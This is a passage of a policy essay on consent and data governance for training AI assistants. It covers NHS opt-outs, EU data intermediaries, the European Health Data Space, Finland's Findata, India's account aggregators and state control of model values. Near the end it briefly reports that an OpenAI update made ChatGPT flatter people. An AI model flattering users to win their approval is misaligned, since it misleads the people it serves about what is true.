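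The best evidence concerns schemes that ask each patient for consent first. A Canadian stroke registry tried this in the early 2000s and enrolled only about half of eligible patients, or fewer. Of those enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the rest, many of whom were too ill to ask. A registry limited to consenting patients would have made stroke look about half as deadly as it was. A 2009 review in the BMJ found that people who agree to the use of their records often differ from those who don't, but not in any consistent direction, so researchers can't simply correct for the difference.

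An opt-out does much less damage if few people use it. Suppose 10% of patients have an illness, 5% of all patients opt out, and patients with the illness are twice as likely to opt out as the others. The remaining records will show a rate of about 9.6%. The error would be far larger in a small community where 40% had opted out, and communities with good reason to distrust the authorities may be the most likely to opt out in such numbers. The European Union's new health data law also gives patients an opt-out, so its designers evidently thought the loss was tolerable.

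Delay is the stronger complaint. UK Biobank's volunteers had agreed to let it follow their health through their records, and it finished recruiting them in 2010. But according to UK Biobank, there was no central way to get all the GP data in England until February 2026, sixteen years later. UK Biobank (2026) expects that data to double the number of recorded cases of some conditions, including dementia, depression and heart failure. GP records also hold the earliest signs of disease (HDR UK, *Linking GP data for consenting research participants is gamechanger*, 2026).

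That delay arose because each practice is legally responsible for its own records, so a study had to deal with thousands of practices. Patients who opted out didn't cause it. The solution was to give people who had consented a way to share their data, which doesn't require overriding anyone else.

GPs are also imperfect guardians of their patients' wishes. In May 2026 the BMA urged practices to stop sharing patient data with outside organisations for a month, as collective action over GPs' contract (Tonkin, 2026, *BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data*). The BMA argued that patients might welcome this, citing reported security breaches at UK Biobank among other things, but it was using their data as leverage in a dispute about something else. Politicians may be no better, since they announced and then abandoned the 2021 plan. *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), an essay by a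 trainee GP, warns of a proposal to give them control of patient records in place of clinicians.

Rushing a health data scheme can delay research more than asking permission first would have. In 2021 the NHS gave patients six weeks' notice of its plan to collect their data, and it still doesn't have the dataset. Foresight's team skipped an independent review and has since lost more than a year.

### When the data records people's preferences

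Suppose a company asks users to let it use their typing corrections so that its keyboard makes fewer mistakes. Two years later, it uses the same corrections to train how its assistant talks to everyone about religion. The corrections never leave users' phones, and each user once agreed to help "improve our products".

Foresight suggests that keeping the data on the phone wouldn't be enough. Its records stayed in a secure environment, but doctors still objected to the purpose they were used for. Permission to use alignment data should therefore name the behaviour that the training is meant to change. Asking for permission before every training run would exasperate people, but moving from spelling to religion is clearly a new purpose and should require new permission. A committee could approve smaller changes if it published its decisions. Its approval should expire when the method changes,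 so that an agreement written for statistical studies doesn't cover a generative model three years later.

The company should also test its opt-out before it collects any data. Hundreds of thousands of people had used the NHS opt-out before the NHS discovered that it could stop their screening letters. A phone user who refuses to let their data be used for training shouldn't lose voice typing.

Groups of users would have even less protection than patients do. A user's choice between two AI responses is usually less private than a medical record, so a claim like Prismall's would probably be weaker. Users in England would be better protected by a contract that lets a cooperative or trustee enforce the terms for all of them.

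The Havasupai's problem could recur too. If enough speakers of a dialect rate responses, the model may learn to imitate the dialect, or to guess who speaks it and treat those people differently. This affects even speakers who contributed no data. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent it, because it protects only individuals. Somebody would need the authority to refuse on the community's behalf before training began.

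If the company went bankrupt, it would have less to sell than 23andMe had, because training on phones would leave it with no central store of corrections. But the buyer would get the model and the software that sends training tasks to people's phones, and could start training for its own purposes the next day on any phone where the old setting was still on. The original terms could prevent this by making consent lapse when the company changes hands, so that the new owner has to ask again. Users would need that term from the start, because it would lower the sale price and a company close to bankruptcy is unlikely to add it.

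## What do public regulators and licensed data intermediaries add?

A law could impose such a term on every company, so that users wouldn't have to bargain for it. Governments already regulate the sharing of other kinds of data. The European Union registers neutral data intermediaries, though few have joined the register. It is also giving national bodies the power to decide who may use medical records, but that system hasn't opened yet. India licenses companies that carry people's consent from one financial firm to another, and its system has reached over a hundred million people.

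### Intermediaries that must stay neutral

The EU's Data Governance Act became law in 2022 and has applied since September 2023. It regulates data intermediation services, which connect people or companies that have data with those that want to use it. The European Commission describes these services as neutral third parties. They may charge for making the connection, but they can't sell the data or develop their own products from it. They must run the service through a separate legal entity, and their prices can't depend on whether a customer buys something else from them. A service that helps individuals exercise their data rights must also act in their best interests.

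Registration is a lighter check than a banking licence. A provider may start work once it has notified its national authority, and that one notification covers the whole EU, according to the Act's text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*.

The Act explicitly covers data cooperatives. If the cooperative in David's case registered, it could negotiate with the coordinator on behalf of its 200,000 members. But it couldn't tune an assistant on their data and sell it; a separate company would have to do that. This rule stops an intermediary from exploiting its members, but it also prevents the organization that represents them from developing the model itself.

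The Act has a second register, for non-profit "data altruism" organisations that collect donated data for purposes such as medical research. According to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's data portal, these organisations must explain how they use the data and let donors withdraw consent.

Few organisations have joined either register. The EU had 24 registered intermediaries in July 2025, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *DGA in practice* (2025). The Commission's list has since grown to 33. France and the Netherlands have 22 of these between them, and 19 of the 27 member states have none. The altruism register had one entry in March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Registre de l'UE des organisations altruistes en matière de données reconnues*. This was Datalog, a Barcelona association through which people can donate data for research on cities. In July 2026 datos.gob.es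 called it one of the pioneers on the list, so a few others may have joined.

Spain has two registered data intermediaries. Beyond the Scope collects and checks people's employment, tax and debt documents, mainly for financial firms. Weber Economía y Salud runs a platform for sharing health and economic data. Neither company's business includes bargaining over how a company trains a model.

### Why have so few signed up?

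The EU had expected 100 to 150 intermediaries. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) counted 27 that November and gives several reasons for the shortfall.

Governments were slow to appoint supervisors. In May 2024 the Commission began proceedings against 18 member states that had not notified it of an authority, and six still hadn't in November 2025. But delay can't fully explain why so few services have registered. According to ACM's *Data Governance Act*, the Dutch regulator began enforcing the Act only in November 2024, yet the Netherlands now has ten registered services, more than any country except France.

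The rules are also expensive to follow. Half of those who responded at a meeting of the EU's data advisory board called the requirement for a separate legal entity especially burdensome, and one mid-sized company said splitting off its service would add more than €1 million in overheads. Intermediaries complained that they couldn't make money without selling extras such as analysis, which the neutrality rules restrict. Some data-sharing groups have avoided the Act by arguing that they fall under its exemption for "closed groups", so the register misses part of the market.

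Lack of income seems the best explanation. A hospital and a drug company that want to share data can sign a contract themselves, so an intermediary that may do little more than introduce them has little to charge for.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would repeal the Data Governance Act and move a lighter version of its rules into the Data Act. Registration would become voluntary, and intermediaries would no longer need a separate legal entity. Because of low uptake, the Commission has also abandoned the detailed rulebook it was due to write for data altruism organisations, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake*.

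The Commission estimated that removing the requirement for a separate entity would cut an intermediary's fixed costs by about 17% and attract 21 to 36 new intermediaries. It based that increase on the 150 intermediaries it had once expected, but only 27 existed. Applying the same percentages to those 27 gives four to six new ones.

A revised draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 29 May, would let a company offer intermediation alongside other services but would still require it to keep the two apart internally. The draft would also allow governments to fund intermediaries, which might do more for their lack of income than any cut in overheads.

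The Commission acknowledged that its changes could weaken oversight and users' trust, but thought the effect would be limited while the market was so small. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the package shifts control towards companies that already hold data. A draft opinion from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI, 2026) calls for stronger safeguards to keep intermediaries neutral. The critics' concern about the voluntary label is reasonable, because an unregistered broker could do the same work without the duty of neutrality, and users could tell the difference only if they knew the label existed. According to the Commission's own document, awareness of these services is limited.

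The package isn't law yet. Member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can start once Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Two of its committees published a joint draft in June that adds new rules on intermediaries (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). But Parliament's negotiations have since paused because of a split in its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's business confederation. A separate package amending the AI Act reached provisional agreement in May (Euronews, *Imperfect AI Omnibus arrives all eyes turn to Digital Omnibus*, 2026). For now, the 2022 rules on intermediaries still apply.

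### Asking a public body for medical records

The EU has chosen a stricter system for health data, in which a public body approves each use. The European Health Data Space, a regulation that entered into force in March 2025, requires every member state to have a health data access body. This body decides who may use medical records for purposes other than treating the patient, such as health research and the training and testing of algorithms. The regulation bans some uses outright, including marketing, decisions about someone's insurance, and the development of harmful products.

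Suppose a company wants to train an assistant to answer questions about blood thinners, using records from three hospitals.

1. The company searches a public catalogue for suitable datasets and applies to the access body. It explains its purpose, which data it needs and how it will protect them.
2. The body checks that the law allows the purpose and that the company has asked for no more data than it needs. It has three months to decide on a complete application, and can take three more.
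3. If the body issues a permit, it requests the records from the hospitals. They have up to three months to supply them, and the body can give them another three.
4. The body normally has two months to prepare the data and put them in a secure environment. It replaces names with codes, or anonymises the data if that is enough for the project.
5. The company trains its model there. It may take out only material that contains no personal data, so a model that had memorised patients' records would have to stay behind.
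6. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing. A permit lasts up to ten years, with one possible extension.

At the normal limits, the company could wait eight months before it started training, or 14 if the body used both extensions.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out doesn't remove someone's records from projects that already have a permit, and member states may override it for certain important public purposes. After the failures in England, much will depend on whether countries test their opt-outs before relying on them.

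Most of the duties on reusing records begin on 26 March 2029. Those for some data, including genetic and clinical trial data, begin two years later. Until then, the best evidence on how such a system works comes from Finland.

### What Finland's permit authority costs researchers

Since 2020, Finland's national permit authority, Findata, has decided applications for projects that combine records from several public bodies or use records from private health providers. Researchers can now send Findata one application instead of applying to each body separately.

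The law gives Findata three months to decide, or six in complicated cases, but Findata fell behind in its first year. After it grants permission, each organisation that holds records still has to extract them, and Findata then has to combine the results.

Under Findata's early price list, an applicant from the EU paid €1,000 for a permit decision and €115 for each hour of work on the data. A project that took 60 hours would have cost €7,900, plus the record holders' own charges and the rent for a secure environment. Since May 2022 that environment has had to pass a security audit, so a university can't put the data on its own unaudited server. Finnish researchers complained that the rules made small projects too expensive and kept Finnish data out of international studies. The government that took office in 2023 promised to revise the law.

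These complaints don't show that the old system was faster overall, and they come from people who would prefer easier access. But a cost of €7,900 that a large AI company would hardly notice might make a doctoral student or a small cooperative give up. A permit system for alignment data could therefore protect users but leave the largest companies with less competition.

Delay might be less of a problem. A company that updates its assistant every month couldn't wait eight months for a permit each time, but one permit could cover many rounds of training if the purpose stayed the same. The access body would have to decide when the purpose had changed, which would be hard if, say, the company moved from training for short replies to training for warmer ones.

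### India's consent carriers

India's account aggregators started work in 2021 under licences from the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank. They move financial records between institutions with the customer's consent, but they can't read the records.

1. The lender asks for her bank records through an aggregator. The request states the purpose, the kind of data, the period it covers and how long the lender may keep it.
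2. Priya opens the aggregator's app, chooses which accounts to include, and approves or rejects the request.
3. The aggregator sends her consent to her bank, which encrypts the records so that only the lender can open them.
4. The aggregator passes on the encrypted records without keeping a copy.

Priya can cancel a continuing consent, which stops further transfers.

In September 2025 the Indian government reported that about 112 million people, roughly 8% of the population, had linked their accounts, and that the system could reach more than 2.2 billion accounts. The second figure counts the accounts that banks have connected, so it is a poor measure of how many people use the service.

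The system grew partly because lenders wanted the records and borrowers wanted quick loans. The Reserve Bank also requires the institutions it regulates to supply data through the system if they want to receive it. European intermediaries, by contrast, have had to find customers for a service few people have heard of, and companies can take data without supplying any.

Priya has less choice than the consent screen suggests. She can refuse the whole request or leave out an account, but she usually can't remove one purpose or shorten the time the lender keeps her records. If she refuses, she may have to send bank statements some other way or go without the loan. Once the lender has her data, the aggregator can't see what the lender does with it.

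India's 2023 data protection law provides for similar "consent managers" outside finance. A consent manager could be useful for alignment data because, unlike a company's single training switch, it could manage separate permissions for separate purposes without reading anyone's conversations. For instance, Ana could let the coordinator use her ratings to train a model on how long its replies should be, but not on medical advice.

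### Why permission to use data doesn't settle a model's values

Suppose groups A, B and C have all these protections. Each user consents through a licensed carrier, a neutral intermediary deals with the coordinator, and a public body approves the training and provides a secure environment. The coordinator then averages the ratings by device and trains the assistant to give response X, which group C strongly dislikes. The coordinator has broken no rule, and the same consents and permit would also have covered training it to give Y or Z.

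The health data bodies come closest to judging values, because they examine each project's purpose and must refuse harmful projects. They could turn down an assistant designed to sell people unnecessary medicines. But if some patients wanted blunt advice and others wanted gentle advice, the permit process would neither settle the disagreement nor let the patients settle it. The law probably doesn't cover such questions because medical researchers rarely need them answered.

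Users also decide individually in all of these systems, so Ana's refusal barely changes the model. Members of group C could organise and refuse together, but the assistant would then learn even less about what they wanted.

The company still decides how an assistant should balance frankness against caution when both are safe and legal, because neither the AI Act nor product liability law covers that choice.

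### Should the state choose instead?

Elected governments have a better claim to make this choice than companies do in one important respect, because voters can remove them. A government also answers to people who don't use an assistant but are harmed by what it does, such as a woman whose former partner wants help harassing her. States already impose values on private businesses. British broadcasters, for example, must cover politics with "due impartiality", and discrimination law limits whom a landlord can turn away. A regulator can also demand training records that users and journalists would never see.

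China exercises extensive state control over AI models. Its 2023 rules for public generative AI services require output to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, developers keep at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse all political questions. This is a sensible engineering method for checking a model's behaviour, and it could also test whether an assistant gives safe advice about medicines. But in China it also enforces the views of a government that people can't vote out.

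Elections don't remove the danger. In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the order named "diversity, equity and inclusion" as an ideology to avoid. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that also sells to the public may find it cheaper to train one model for both. A different president could define neutrality differently, and assistants might then change their manner after each election.

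A majority can also outvote a minority in parliament, just as it can in training. If group A elected the government with its 60% of the votes, ministers could require averaging by device, and the assistant would still give X. Courts might protect group C if X violated its members' rights, but not if the members merely disliked X.

Another disadvantage of state control is that it applies to every company at once. When OpenAI's update made ChatGPT flatter people, users could try a competitor the same day. If a regulator had ordered all companies to reward users' approval, users would have had no better alternative, and the government might have taken months to change the order. A state that ran the training itself could also learn too much. If it scored responses by region or religion to protect minorities, it would know which communities disagreed with it.

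These dangers are smaller if the state regulates how companies choose and leaves most choices to them and their users. It could require a company to publish its aggregation rule, report how well the model serves different groups, and reply to objections before release. Parliament could still ban specific outputs, such as instructions for building weapons, through laws that the public can debate and courts can review.

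Even rules about procedure involve values. If a regulator asked for results by region but not by dialect, a model could treat speakers of one dialect badly without anyone noticing. The regulator would therefore need to be independent of ministers as well as companies. The Council's May draft of the Digital Omnibus requires authorities supervising intermediaries to be independent, but explains this as independence from the organisations they supervise. That is probably enough for checking whether a data broker keeps two parts of its business apart, but it would be too little for an authority that could influence how an assistant talks about the government.
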